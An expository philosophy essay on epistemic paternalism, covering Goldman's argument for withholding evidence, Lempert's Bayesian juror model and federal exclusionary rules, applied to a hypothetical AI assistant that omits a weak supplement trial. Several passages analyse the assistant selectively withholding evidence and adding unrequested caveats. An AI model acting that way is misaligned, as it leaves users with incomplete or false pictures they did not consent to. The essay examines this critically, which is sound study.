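# Epistemic paternalism and AI control of what information users receive

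## What counts as epistemic paternalism

Epistemic paternalism is interfering with a person's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. Ordinary paternalism restricts what people do to keep them safe or healthy, as seat belt laws do, while epistemic paternalism aims at what they believe. In the standard example, a judge keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury so that the jurors will weigh the remaining evidence better. The philosopher Alvin Goldman coined the term in 1991. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's book *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) defends the practice, arguing that people are not always better off with more freedom to inquire as they please. The topic now bears on AI assistants because every reply they give includes some of the available information and omits the rest.

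Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether an herbal supplement helps people sleep. The assistant's search returns six trials. Five are fairly large and find little or no effect. The sixth had eighteen participants and no placebo group, and it reported a very large benefit. The assistant expects the user to give that result too much weight, so it leaves the trial out, describes the other five accurately and concludes that the supplement probably does little. Everything the assistant tells her is true, but she doesn't know the sixth trial exists.

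In this debate, inquiry means gathering and weighing information to answer a question. According to Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, Ahlstrom-Vij treats inquiry as something a person does, using methods she chooses because they seem likely to lead her to true beliefs and away from false ones. Inquiry is therefore broader than forming a belief. Nobody can believe something on command, so anyone who wants to change another person's beliefs has to influence her inquiry. The user is inquiring both when she types her question and when she compares the five trials.

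Evidence is whatever bears on the truth of an answer, and a person's total evidence is everything she has to go on. The sixth trial is evidence, though poor, and the assistant has withheld the truth that the trial took place and reported what it did. Joly Chock and Matheson draw attention to this feature in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*. A law against false advertising shields an audience from falsehoods, but the harder cases are those in which someone withholds truths, because people can reason badly from truths too.

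An epistemic good is anything that makes someone better off as a believer, such as true belief, knowledge or understanding. Gaining an epistemic good can reduce a person's overall welfare. For example, a patient who learns that she has an untreatable disease may be more miserable even though she understands her condition better.

Veritism is the view that true belief and the avoidance of error are the only ultimate epistemic goods. Veritists value understanding and good reasoning only because they tend to produce true beliefs. On this view, if the user ends up right about the supplement, the assistant has only helped her. Someone who also values understanding for its own sake would see a loss, since she never learned why an eighteen-person trial without a placebo group is such weak evidence.

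### Ahlstrom-Vij's three conditions

In his book chapter *Epistemic Paternalism Defined*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) applies the term "epistemic paternalism" to practices that place external constraints on how people access, collect and evaluate information. He counts a practice as epistemically paternalistic when it meets three conditions.

1. Interference: it limits people's freedom to carry out their inquiry as they choose.
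2. Non-consultation: whoever interferes does not ask those people whether they want the interference.
3. Improvement: at least one purpose of the interference is to make those same people epistemically better off.

Each condition is a little easier to meet than it looks. Interference can happen without hiding anything. A health department that makes clinicians use a statistical prediction model, because clinicians overrate their own judgment, constrains which information they collect, and Croce counts this as interference. The second condition can be met even if the people affected would have welcomed the interference had someone asked them. The third concerns the purpose of the interference, not its success, so an interference that backfires is still epistemically paternalistic. That purpose can also be one of several, since Bullock includes the words "exclusively or not" when stating the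 condition in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*.

Omitting the trial seems to meet all three conditions, but that depends on the reason for the omission. The improvement condition would fail if the assistant had dropped the trial to keep the reply under a word limit. It would also fail if the company behind the assistant sold a rival sleeping pill and had arranged for the omission, and in that case the user would have a different and probably more serious complaint.

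### Jackson's definitions and the cases that break them

In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Elizabeth Jackson arrives at her preferred definition by criticizing three others. The first, a narrow one in the spirit of Goldman's paper, is withholding evidence from someone, without their consent, to make it more likely that they believe truths or avoid errors. Its last clause assumes veritism, which is controversial, so her second definition replaces that clause with "for their own epistemic good" and leaves open what that good is.

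The words "withholding evidence" are more of a problem, because one can also interfere by giving someone evidence. Jackson offers two examples in which people end up with true beliefs they did not want. In the lighter one, someone reveals how a film ends to a person who had asked not to hear it. The serious one, from Bullock's work, involves doctors who tell patients about their own medical condition after the patients have chosen not to know.

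A person can also interfere without changing the evidence. A philosophy teacher can present two theories fairly but emphasize simplicity and skip explanatory power, so that most of the class settles on the simpler theory. Experiments have found that people often reach different conclusions when the same facts are presented in a different order, and Jackson cites a proposal to improve patients' choices between treatments by putting the most important information first. Bullock adds deception and coercion as forms of interference. A physics teacher may deceive students by presenting Newtonian mechanics as the complete account of motion, because students who start there find quantum mechanics easier later. A threat cannot produce a belief directly, but it can make a frightened person read one side's literature until he believes it.

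To cover all this, Jackson's third definition replaces withholding with interference in someone's inquiry, without their consent and for their own epistemic good. An assistant could therefore report all six trials and still interfere with the user's inquiry, for instance by placing the sixth after five discouraging paragraphs or by calling it worthless before giving its result.

Jackson writes of "consent" where Ahlstrom-Vij and Bullock write of consultation, and she gives a counterexample to their wording. Someone asks a friend whether she would mind a certain interference, hears that she would, and goes ahead anyway. He has consulted her, so the non-consultation condition, read literally, absurdly implies that he is not a paternalist. Croce reads the condition more generously, so that it also covers an interferer who knows what the other person wants and disregards it. Ahlstrom-Vij's account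 handles the case on that reading, but "consent" still expresses the idea better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry adds that acting without a person's consent differs from acting against her will. She may have no view because, like the user with five trials, she does not know that anything is going on.

The third definition appears to count writing a book as paternalistic, which hardly anyone would accept. Suppose a philosopher publishes a new work on the philosophy of mind, and students learn a good deal from it, some changing their views radically. The philosopher has affected their inquiry and benefited them, and none of them consented to the writing of the book. Jackson concludes, first, that epistemic paternalism has to be intentional, since everybody leaves almost everybody else uninformed about almost everything all the time. But requiring intention does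 not exclude the book, because the philosopher did mean to improve some readers' beliefs, and a paternalist need not have particular people in mind. A government that walls off a dangerous stretch of mountain path, for example, does not know who will come walking. Jackson then turns to consent. A student who opens the book in the library has agreed to read it, and that seems to be the agreement that matters.

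Both points are hard to apply to an AI assistant. If a company's staff instructed the assistant to leave out poor studies for users' benefit, they plainly intend the omission. But training might produce the same habit without anyone having chosen it. If the system has no intentions of its own, such an omission would fall outside Jackson's definition, although its effect on the user would be identical. As for consent, the user chose to open the assistant, much as the student chose to open the book, and she surely accepts that a short answer will be selective, but that doesn't mean she accepts an omission based on a guess that she would misread the evidence. If she had asked for placebo-controlled trials only, leaving out other studies would clearly not be paternalistic.

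Jackson's last case is a talkative neighbor who tells people more about his day and his children than they asked or care to know. She thinks this is hardly paternalism, and neither is handing a friend an interesting book. Interference comes in degrees, ranging from the neighbor's chatter to selective presentation to lies, threats and brainwashing. Her fourth definition therefore requires the interference to be both intentional and significant. She concedes that "significantly" is vague and does not set a threshold. One unrequested sentence of background in an assistant's reply probably interferes about as little as the neighbor does, while an omission that changes the user's conclusion interferes considerably more.

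### Who benefits, from what motive, and with what competence

Bullock sorts cases of epistemic paternalism in three ways, one of which is by who benefits. In direct epistemic paternalism, the person whose inquiry is interfered with is also the one who benefits, as when a doctor tells a patient an unwelcome diagnosis for the patient's own good. In indirect epistemic paternalism, someone else benefits, as when a tutor falsely warns one student of a surprise exam so that she will study and then help her classmates.

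Her second distinction is between unmixed interferences, whose only purpose is to make the person epistemically better off, and mixed ones, which have other purposes too. Keeping evidence from jurors is usually mixed, since the judge wants a just verdict as well as accurate jurors.

The third distinction is based on competence. Interference is soft when the person cannot make sound decisions about her own inquiry, as with a young child at school, and hard when she can and others ought to respect those decisions. The controversial cases are the hard, direct ones, and Bullock limits her argument to them.

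Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, doubts that anyone can draw a clean line between soft and hard paternalism. He describes a gifted mathematics student whose professor gives him a famous problem without mentioning that mathematicians solved it long ago, because he will learn more by struggling with it. The student is an adult, but he cannot yet judge which approach would teach him more. In Croce's other example, Jerry shortlists job applicants and has a bias against women that he does not notice, so his colleague Kate quietly removes the names from the applications before he reads them. Jerry is competent in the ordinary sense but poorly placed to make decisions about this inquiry. If the student and Jerry count as soft cases, so does a user who has never learned why placebo groups matter, and so does nearly everyone on some subject. Croce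 says he has no ready solution. For an assistant that answers strangers on every topic, the distinction gives little guidance beyond obvious cases, such as small children.

The distinction between mixed and unmixed motives leads to Jackson's deeper worry that hardly anyone interferes with another person's inquiry for purely epistemic reasons. Schools exclude drug dealers' views from health class because they want pupils to stay off drugs. Regulators police advertising because it affects what people buy. Jackson suspects that if jurors' false beliefs somehow led to fairer verdicts, a judge would lose interest in whether those beliefs were accurate. The clear cases of purely epistemic motive come from abstract teaching, such as when a professor steers students through the dispute over whether universals exist simply so that they will understand it.

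Jackson presents a dilemma about motive. If epistemic paternalism requires a purely epistemic motive, philosophers have spent much effort on something that rarely happens, and most of their examples don't qualify. If mixed motives are enough, it becomes unclear how epistemic paternalism differs from ordinary paternalism. She mentions two ways to settle the mixed cases. An act could count if the epistemic reason outweighs the others, or if that reason would have been enough by itself to motivate the interferer. For the rest of her discussion, she excludes any act whose main motive is not epistemic.

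The second proposal is easier to apply. The test is whether the assistant would still have left out the sixth trial if nothing practical depended on the answer, for example if the user had wanted the fact for a crossword. If so, the assistant omitted it out of concern for accurate belief. If the assistant would have omitted the trial only when the user was about to spend money or stop taking her medicine, the omission is ordinary paternalism carried out by means of information. Bullock bases an argument against epistemic paternalism on this choice between epistemic value and welfare.

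### Selecting and interfering

An assistant has to leave most information out of any reply, so not every omission should count as interference. Otherwise, every reply would be a candidate for paternalism, and the term would not help distinguish some replies from others.

A scientist who summarizes a long report for the public leaves out most of the technical detail for the readers' sake, without consulting them. This is not paternalism, because the readers are still free to inquire. The summary leads them to the same conclusions as the full report would, and anyone who wants the detail can find it. The same is true of an assistant that condenses forty similar trials into a paragraph.

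Some writers would not try to separate epistemic paternalism from other ways of influencing belief. Bernal and Axtell (2020) report in the collection *Epistemic Paternalism* that one contributor, Fabien Medvecky, considers interfering with each other's beliefs mundane and necessary, and thinks the speakers to suspect are those who give it no thought. Medvecky is surely right that all communication shapes belief. But although a scientist shapes belief both by shortening a report and by burying half of its findings, readers have reason to care which the scientist has done.

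Suppose a technical literature that lay readers cannot easily access supports two broad claims. Researchers want the public to reach a certain true conclusion, so they publish only the claim that leads to it. This looks like interference, because readers have no practical way to find the other claim. The researchers could avoid the charge by giving a representative summary that lets people make up their own minds on whatever question they bring to it. The summary would have to include the second claim somewhere a reader might come across it, but would not have to repeat it throughout. A footnote near the end would be a borderline case.

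The supplement example fails this test. The sixth trial was the only positive one, so omitting it leaves the user believing that no trial has ever found a benefit. That belief is false even if her view of the supplement is correct. If there had been a dozen small positive trials, omitting one would not have misled anyone. The test therefore depends on what the user believes after reading the reply, not on how many facts the reply omits. The assistant could easily have passed it by mentioning that one very small trial without a placebo group had reported a large effect.

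Choosing an order is different because some information has to come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same point from the literature on nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that leave all of them open. A cafeteria must put some food at eye level, so it may as well put the healthy food there. Jackson suggests that putting the most illuminating information first could be an epistemic nudge, and one of the few forms of epistemic paternalism that almost nobody would object to. An assistant has to choose some order, but it can avoid putting inconvenient information late in the expectation that the reader will stop before reaching it.

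*Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism* (Simpson 2022) describes a well-read library visitor who overhears a stranger say that she has come for books on the Vietnam War. One of the books on the shelf is much less reliable than the rest, so he hides it in his bag until she has gone. Even if his motive is purely epistemic, he has interfered, because he took away an option she would otherwise have had. Simpson observes that he could have talked to her instead. If he had asked what she wanted to learn, his intervention would have been collaborative help. An AI assistant would interfere in a similar way if it denied knowing about the unreliable book, but not if it just recommended the others. An assistant is well placed to ask what the user wants, since they are already in conversation. If it leaves a weak trial out of its answer, a brief note saying so would let her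 ask to see it.

Another of Simpson's examples is even closer to the opening exchange. A lecturer suspects that a student paid someone to write his essay and asks a colleague what she makes of the evidence. He doesn't mention that the student became defensive when he raised the matter, because he thinks a defensive reaction is easy to misread. Simpson regards this kind of withholding as justifiable in principle. But the lecturer wants help with his own question and still has all the evidence, whereas the assistant withholds evidence from a user who is trying to answer a question of her own.

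The interferer also doesn't need any official control over what others hear. Joly Chock and Matheson argue that a speaker who withholds her testimony because her audience is likely to misunderstand it acts paternalistically toward that audience. They are discussing speakers from oppressed groups, and they think this silence is permissible. The assistant also acted because it expected misunderstanding, and on their account that reason is enough to make the purpose paternalistic.

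The remaining hard case involves no withholding. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, imagines a father who wants his daughter to study law instead of going to graduate school in philosophy and who overwhelms her with reasons. The reasons may all be good. Tsai holds that giving reasons can still be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of the other person's judgment, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is hers to work through. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, accepts that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but holds that the wrong lies in going against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic. That is plausible for the father's method, since reasons work by changing beliefs, but his goal is a career for his daughter, so he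 would not qualify by Jackson's stricter standard.

An assistant can do what the father does by adding information, caveats or corrections that the user did not ask for. A standard caution that every user receives expresses no opinion of anyone in particular. Six paragraphs of caution added because something in the user's phrasing suggested gullibility are much closer to Tsai's case, even if every paragraph is accurate. An assistant that includes everything to avoid the charge of withholding information could therefore still be paternalistic.

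### Description and justification

None of this settles whether the assistant did anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends defining "paternalistic" without moral words if possible, although people often use it as a reproach. Two people can then agree that an act is paternalistic and still argue about whether it was right. The literature uses "epistemic paternalism" in two senses. Bernal and Axtell use it primarily for the thesis that some such practices are justified, while Jackson uses it for the practices themselves. Jackson's usage is safer because it allows a person to say without contradiction that epistemic paternalism is common and always wrong.

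Jackson distinguishes whether an epistemically paternalistic act is epistemically justified, meaning that on balance it promotes epistemic goods, from whether it is justified all things considered, once moral and practical reasons count as well. The two can differ. For example, leaving out the sixth trial might give most users a more accurate view of the supplement and still wrong them, because it was up to them to decide what to read. Goldman's original argument concerned only epistemic justification, so even a sound moral objection to epistemic paternalism does not refute it.

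## Goldman's case for withholding evidence

Goldman's 1991 paper begins with the requirement of total evidence, a rule that few philosophers dispute. Under this rule, a person should base her beliefs on all the evidence she has. A stronger version adds that she should collect more evidence whenever she can do so with almost no effort or expense. For example, a detective with a fingerprint and an alibi in her file should not ignore the alibi, and if she could check it with one phone call, she should make the call.

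Goldman formulates and rejects what can be called the control norm, which applies when one person is about to form a belief and another controls her evidence. Under this norm, the controller should, from a purely epistemic point of view, make available all the relevant evidence he can supply with negligible effort and expense. The norm seems to follow from the idea that an inquirer should use all the evidence. But courts, schools and regulators routinely break it, and Goldman argues that some of them have good epistemic reasons for doing so.

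The words "purely epistemic" exclude some easy counterexamples. A court that refuses to hear an illegally obtained confession may be protecting suspects from the police, a reason unrelated to what jurors ought to believe. Jackson notes that Goldman knew courts have many such reasons. To refute the norm, he needs cases in which withholding relevant evidence from people makes their beliefs more accurate.

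### The argument step by step

Goldman's main example is a judge who keeps a defendant's past crimes from the jury. In a passage quoted by Pritchard (2013) in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, Goldman compares rules that exclude such evidence to parents keeping dangerous toys away from children. The rules protect jurors from their own "folly." The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person should base her beliefs on all the evidence she has.
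2. From a purely epistemic point of view, the best way of controlling evidence is the one that leaves people with the most accurate beliefs.
3. People weigh some evidence so badly that they end up further from the truth with it than without it.
4. Someone who controls the evidence can sometimes recognize these cases in advance.
5. So a controller can sometimes make people's beliefs more accurate by withholding relevant evidence, even if supplying it would cost nothing (from 3 and 4).
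6. So the control norm is false (from 2 and 5).

Premise 1 is not needed to derive the conclusion. It is included because the argument would be much less interesting if it worked only by giving up the requirement of total evidence.

One rule can hold without the other because they apply to people in different positions. Suppose a juror has learned of a past conviction and suspects that she is giving it too much weight. She should give it less weight, which still uses it. If she can't detect her mistake, no rule about using her evidence will help her. The judge can foresee the mistake and decide whether she hears the evidence that would cause it. A juror who never hears of the conviction still satisfies the requirement, since she uses all the evidence she has. So does the judge, whose total evidence includes the conviction and what he knows about how jurors react to convictions.

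The stronger version of the requirement is harder to reconcile with withholding evidence. A juror who wants to collect all the evidence she can with little effort will want to look up the defendant's record, and the court has to stop her. She breaks no rule by failing to collect evidence the court has made unavailable, but the court is preventing her from doing what a conscientious inquirer would normally do.

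Premise 2 comes from Goldman's veritism. In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (2009) extends the view to degrees of belief, so that believing a truth to degree .90 is better than believing it to degree .70. He also treats a judge's control over evidence as a social practice that philosophers can assess by its effects on true belief. In *Naturalized Epistemology and the Law of Evidence*, Allen and Leiter (2001) apply the same test to American evidence law, asking whether each truth-seeking rule makes jurors more likely to reach true beliefs. Like Goldman, they hold that advice about belief must take account of what people can do. The control norm would suit a jury of ideal reasoners, who could expect to lose nothing by receiving more evidence, but whether it suits an actual jury depends on how its members reason. Pritchard is broadly sympathetic to Goldman but rejects premise 2 as it stands because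 he thinks a paternalist should care about more than true belief.

Pritchard also repeats Goldman's own point that an accurate jury mainly benefits the defendant. But the argument depends only on the jurors' beliefs improving, which can happen even if the defendant has more at stake than they do.

### Schools, advertising and news

Goldman finds the same practice outside the courts. Schools decide what pupils will read and hear and, as Joly Chock and Matheson observe, do not consult them. A biology course that leaves out creationism withholds arguments that some pupils would find persuasive. Goldman admits that constitutional questions about religion in public education give schools a separate reason for the omission, which complicates the example.

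The phrase "at negligible cost" also makes the school example weaker than it looks. The control norm forbids an omission only if the school could easily have covered the material, and school hours are limited, so most omissions from a curriculum don't violate it. An omission that does violate the norm counts against it only if pupils would have drawn the wrong conclusions from the material.

The same qualification applies to news, where Goldman has in mind decisions about which stories to cover and how. An editor who drops a story for lack of space does not break the norm. She does break it if she has plenty of space but drops an early report of a vaccine's side effect because she expects readers to mistake a handful of cases for an established finding. Her readers may have more accurate beliefs as a result.

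Goldman says advertising regulation aims to keep buyers from believing falsehoods about products. The usual rationale is that buyers can't easily find out the facts themselves. Sellers praise good and bad products alike, so their praise is very weak evidence. Buyers who take it at face value overrate it and would lose almost nothing without it. This is probably the easiest of Goldman's examples to accept, but it offers limited support for the judge's decision, because the judge withholds true information that may be relevant to guilt.

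These examples show that institutions break the control norm, but not that people hold more accurate beliefs as a result, which premises 3 and 4 require. A numerical example can show how badly people must misjudge a piece of evidence before they are better off without it.

### A past conviction in numbers

Goldman draws on a model by the legal scholar Richard Lempert, whose *Modeling Relevance* (1977) uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule is simplest when stated in odds. Odds of 1:1 are a probability of 50%, and odds of 2:1 are a probability of 67%.

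New odds of guilt = old odds of guilt × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding the evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by the probability of finding it if he is innocent. In Lempert's example, the culprit left type A blood at the scene, the defendant has type A blood, and so does half of the suspect population. A match is certain if he is guilty and has a probability of one half if he is innocent, so the ratio is 2 and even odds of guilt become 2:1. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged and is irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* entry, scholars now commonly use likelihood ratios to measure the relevance of evidence at trial.

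Jurors can get the ratio badly wrong through one mistaken assumption. Lempert imagines an assault trial in which the defendant is a heroin addict. One assailant in 500 is an addict, compared with one in 1,000 people who never commit assault, so the addiction should double the odds of guilt. Jurors who think that only one non-assailant in 10,000 is an addict will multiply the odds by twenty, even if their estimate for assailants is right.

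Suppose the other evidence in a trial leaves the odds of guilt even, and the defendant's past conviction should double them. The table compares what jurors would believe if the judge withheld the conviction with what they would believe if they heard about it and gave it too much weight.

| What happens | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt | Error in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors hear of the conviction and weigh it correctly | 2:1 | 67% | None |
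| The judge withholds the conviction | 1:1 | 50% | Too low by a factor of 2 |
| Jurors hear of it and multiply the odds by ten | 10:1 | 91% | Too high by a factor of 5 |
| Jurors hear of it and multiply the odds by three | 3:1 | 75% | Too high by a factor of 1.5 |

If jurors treat the conviction as multiplying the odds by ten, their estimate ends up 24 percentage points too high. Withholding the conviction leaves it 17 points too low, which is a smaller error. If they multiply the odds by only three, their estimate is 8 points too high, and withholding the conviction makes it less accurate. Jurors overrate the evidence in both cases, so the fact that people overrate evidence is not by itself a reason to withhold it.

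### How much exaggeration it takes

A general rule follows if we measure the size of an error as the difference between the logarithms of the jurors' odds and the correct odds. On this measure, odds too high by a factor of two are as wrong as odds too low by a factor of two. Let O be the odds before the conviction comes up, t its true weight and p its perceived weight, with t greater than 1. The correct odds are then tO. Jurors who don't hear of the conviction stay at O, and those who do move to pO.

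Error from withholding = log(tO) − log(O) = log t

Error from disclosing, if jurors overrate the conviction = log(pO) − log(tO) = log p − log t

If jurors overrate evidence that truly raises the odds, withholding it gives the smaller error only when log p − log t is greater than log t. This means the perceived weight p must exceed t², the square of the true weight. The past conviction has a true weight of 2, so the threshold is 4. Withholding it gives the smaller error if jurors give it a weight of ten, but not if they give it a weight of three.

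Under this rule, withholding evidence helps only if jurors would exaggerate it by a factor larger than its true weight. Jurors who underrate the evidence but see which way it points always do better with it. The one exception is that jurors are also better off without the evidence if they get its direction wrong and treat evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence.

The threshold rises quickly with the strength of the evidence. Lempert gives two examples in which jurors exaggerate the evidence tenfold, reading a true ratio of 2 as 20 in one and a true ratio of 100 as 1,000 in the other. The first error exceeds the threshold because 20 is well above the square of 2, but the second doesn't because 1,000 is far below the square of 100. Jurors who start at even odds and hear the stronger evidence move to 99.9% when they should be at 99%, but without it they would stay at 50%. Lempert concludes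 that courts should rarely, if ever, exclude strong evidence merely because jurors may overrate it.

Withholding helps most when the evidence is weak. If the eighteen-person supplement trial, properly weighed, raises the odds that the supplement works by a tenth, the threshold is only 1.21. A user who raises her odds by half after hearing of the trial ends up further from the correct odds than one who never hears of it. An assistant that leaves out the trial may therefore make her belief about the supplement more accurate.

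### What the model leaves out

The exact threshold depends on the measure of error. When error is measured in percentage points, the break-even weight for the past conviction is 5 instead of 4, and it changes with the other evidence. Suppose the other evidence had already brought the odds to 4:1, or 80%. The conviction should then raise the probability to 88.9%, but jurors who multiplied the odds by ten would reach 97.6%. They would still be slightly closer to the correct figure than jurors who stayed at 80%, although they misread the conviction just as badly as before.

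A larger difficulty is what "closer to the truth" means. The example compares jurors' beliefs with the probability that the evidence supports, but each defendant is either guilty or innocent. Suppose three defendants are each 67% likely to be guilty, and two are guilty and one is innocent. Jurors who are 91% confident of guilt in every case have an average degree of belief in the truth of .64, compared with .50 for jurors who never hear of the convictions. If epistemic value were degree of belief in the truth, disclosure would be better despite the tenfold reading. Goldman only ranks degrees of belief, so he isn't committed to that scale, but the case for withholding needs one that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the penalty is the square of the error, the average penalties are .28 with disclosure and .25 with withholding, so withholding is better.

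A jury also has to reach a verdict. Lempert suggests that proof beyond a reasonable doubt may mean a probability of at least .91, which would be the right threshold if convicting an innocent person were ten times as regrettable as acquitting a guilty one. Jurors who multiply even odds by ten reach that threshold, so they would convict a defendant whose guilt is only 67% probable. Withholding the past conviction prevents this. But if the other evidence had brought the odds to 6:1, the past conviction would properly raise them to 12:1, which is enough to convict. Withholding it would then produce an acquittal that the full evidence does not support, even though the rule about squares still favors withholding.

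Evidence of past crimes can also affect a verdict without distorting jurors' estimates of guilt. Lempert points out that jurors may mind less about wrongly convicting someone they regard as evil. If they think such a mistake is only five times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, they will convict when they put the probability of guilt above .83. A judge who withholds the defendant's record for this reason is correcting the jurors' standard of proof. Their beliefs about guilt may already be accurate, so this reason for exclusion doesn't support epistemic paternalism.

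Lester, Persico and Visschers (2008), in *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials*, identify a benefit of exclusion that is absent from the single-item model. They assume that processing evidence takes jurors effort, so a judge can exclude one item to get the jury to concentrate on more informative ones. This could raise accuracy even if jurors would have given the excluded item its proper weight.

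The most serious alternative to withholding evidence is explaining it. When jurors seem likely to overrate strong evidence, Lempert prefers to give them the information they need to assess it. In the example, a judge might tell the jury how often people with similar records turn out to be innocent of a new charge. If that reduced the weight jurors gave the conviction from ten to three, they would still overrate it, but they would do better with it than without it. Someone attracted to the control norm could revise it to require controllers to supply all the evidence together with whatever people need to weigh it. Goldman's argument defeats the revised norm only if explanation sometimes fails or would place a considerable burden on the controller.

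### Who decides, and how often

Goldman permits only some of those who control information to withhold it. Croce quotes his condition that "we must have grounds for taking the agent to be an expert." On Croce's reading, Goldman's expert is someone who has true answers to the central questions in a field or can find them. The condition fits the model, because a controller who misjudges the true weight of a piece of evidence will withhold the wrong things. But the controller also has to estimate its perceived weight, and knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee knowing how other people will misread it.

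Allen and Leiter add that rules of evidence must allow for the weaknesses of judges as well as jurors. Keeping bad science from a jury may be sensible in principle, but judges have to decide which science is bad, and most have no scientific training. A rule excluding evidence that does mislead jurors could still make verdicts less accurate if judges apply it poorly.

Goldman's other limit is that state control over information calls for special caution. Readers who distrust one newspaper's choices can usually buy another, but a government that bans a publication can keep it from everyone, including people who might have found out that the ban was a mistake.

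Even with these limits, the argument refutes the control norm as Goldman states it, provided one accepts accuracy as the test. The norm has no exceptions, so a single case in which withholding evidence improves accuracy is enough. A controller may therefore sometimes have no epistemic reason, on balance, to provide relevant evidence, even when it is easy to share.

How often this happens depends on the true and perceived weights of evidence, which nobody has measured for most kinds. Lempert offers the model as an aid to thinking about legal rules and does not recommend that jurors calculate with it. Allen and Leiter warn that errors people make in a laboratory may not persist in a real trial, where lawyers cross-examine witnesses and jurors deliberate.

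The argument also doesn't determine who should decide what to withhold. Withholding a fact might improve people's beliefs even if nobody available could be relied on to pick the right fact. The courtroom offers some protection against bad choices, since the lawyers on both sides usually know what the judge has excluded and can appeal. The user who asked about the supplement had nobody who knew what was withheld and could challenge it.

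## Rules that keep evidence from juries

Courts have unusually detailed rules about when to withhold evidence from people who must reach a conclusion. An exclusionary rule keeps relevant evidence from whoever decides the facts, usually a jury. American federal courts take most of their exclusionary rules from the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) gives the text as of December 2024.

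The rules start from a principle close to Goldman's control norm. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Rule 402 makes relevant evidence admissible unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule provides otherwise. Three of the exceptions are easiest to understand through a single trial.

### One trial and three rules

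Suppose a man named Keller is on trial for robbing a credit union. A masked robber handed the teller a note, injured a security guard and left with $9,000. The teller thinks she recognizes Keller's voice. Prosecutors also want to tell the jury about his conviction for another robbery eight years ago and a neighbor's remark to a police officer, and to show them photographs of the guard's injuries.

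Under Rule 404(b), the prosecutor may not use the conviction to argue that Keller is the kind of man who robs credit unions and so probably robbed this one. She may use it for another purpose, such as proving motive, a plan or the robber's identity. If Keller wrote his note in the earlier robbery in green ink on the back of a church bulletin, and this robber did too, the conviction helps to identify Keller without any appeal to his character. To use it this way, she must give the defense written notice before trial and explain her reasoning.

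The judge might also admit the conviction if Keller testifies, because Rule 609 lets prosecutors use some past convictions to challenge a witness's honesty. If a defendant's past crime did not involve dishonesty, the judge must find that the conviction's value in assessing the defendant's honesty as a witness outweighs its prejudicial effect. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments for the federal judiciary, found that many courts had misapplied this test and admitted convictions similar to the crime charged. In May 2026 it voted 7–2 to recommend a stricter test that requires the value to substantially outweigh the prejudice.

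Rule 802 bars hearsay, which *Article VIII · Hearsay* defines as a statement made outside the current trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Keller's neighbor told an officer that she saw him burning a ski mask, and she has since moved abroad. The officer can't repeat her remark to prove that Keller burned a mask, but he might be allowed to repeat it to explain why he searched the yard. The rule has many exceptions, and lawmakers keep adjusting its reach. An order of the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) changed the definition, effective December 1, 2026, to exclude a witness's earlier statement if it conflicts with her testimony and lawyers can cross-examine her about it. If the neighbor came to court and denied seeing a mask, jurors could now treat her original remark as evidence that she had seen one.

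The photographs fall under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its probative value (its value as proof). The dangers include unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury and wasting time. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if jurors may not evaluate it rationally, not just because it hurts one side. Otherwise, as *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* points out, a confession would be the first thing excluded. If Keller's lawyer agrees that the robber badly hurt the guard, the photographs prove very little and may make jurors eager to punish somebody. The drafters' note reproduced in *Rule 403* directs judges to consider whether an instruction to the jury would control the danger and whether the party has other means of proof. A judge who thinks the value and the danger are about equal must admit the photographs.

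Judges also use Rule 403 to exclude accurate general information. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. Nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case, and it might have led jurors to distrust genuine ones. This is very close to Goldman's argument, because the court expected accurate information to make jurors' beliefs worse.

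### Which rules are about accuracy

Many exclusionary rules have nothing to do with jurors' mistakes. The table separates the usual reasons for some of them.

| Rule | What it keeps out | Reason based on accuracy | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 403 | Evidence with serious drawbacks | Jurors may be confused or swayed by emotion | Trials should not waste time |
| Rule 404(b) | Other crimes, as proof of character | Jurors may give a criminal record too much weight | Defendants should answer only for the crime charged, and police should not simply pursue people with records |
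| Rule 802 | Secondhand statements, as proof of what they assert | Nobody can cross-examine the original speaker | Defendants have a right to confront their accusers |
| Rule 407 | Repairs after an accident, as proof of negligence | Careful owners make repairs too | Owners should not fear that a repair will count against them |
| Privilege | Confidential talks, such as those between lawyer and client | None | Clients need to speak freely |
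| Constitutional limits on searches | Evidence that police seized illegally | None | Police should gain nothing by breaking the law |

Only the rules in the accuracy column support epistemic paternalism, so defenders of Goldman can't cite all of evidence law as precedent. Fratantonio notes in *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?* that philosophers often treat the rule against character evidence as the standard example of epistemic paternalism.

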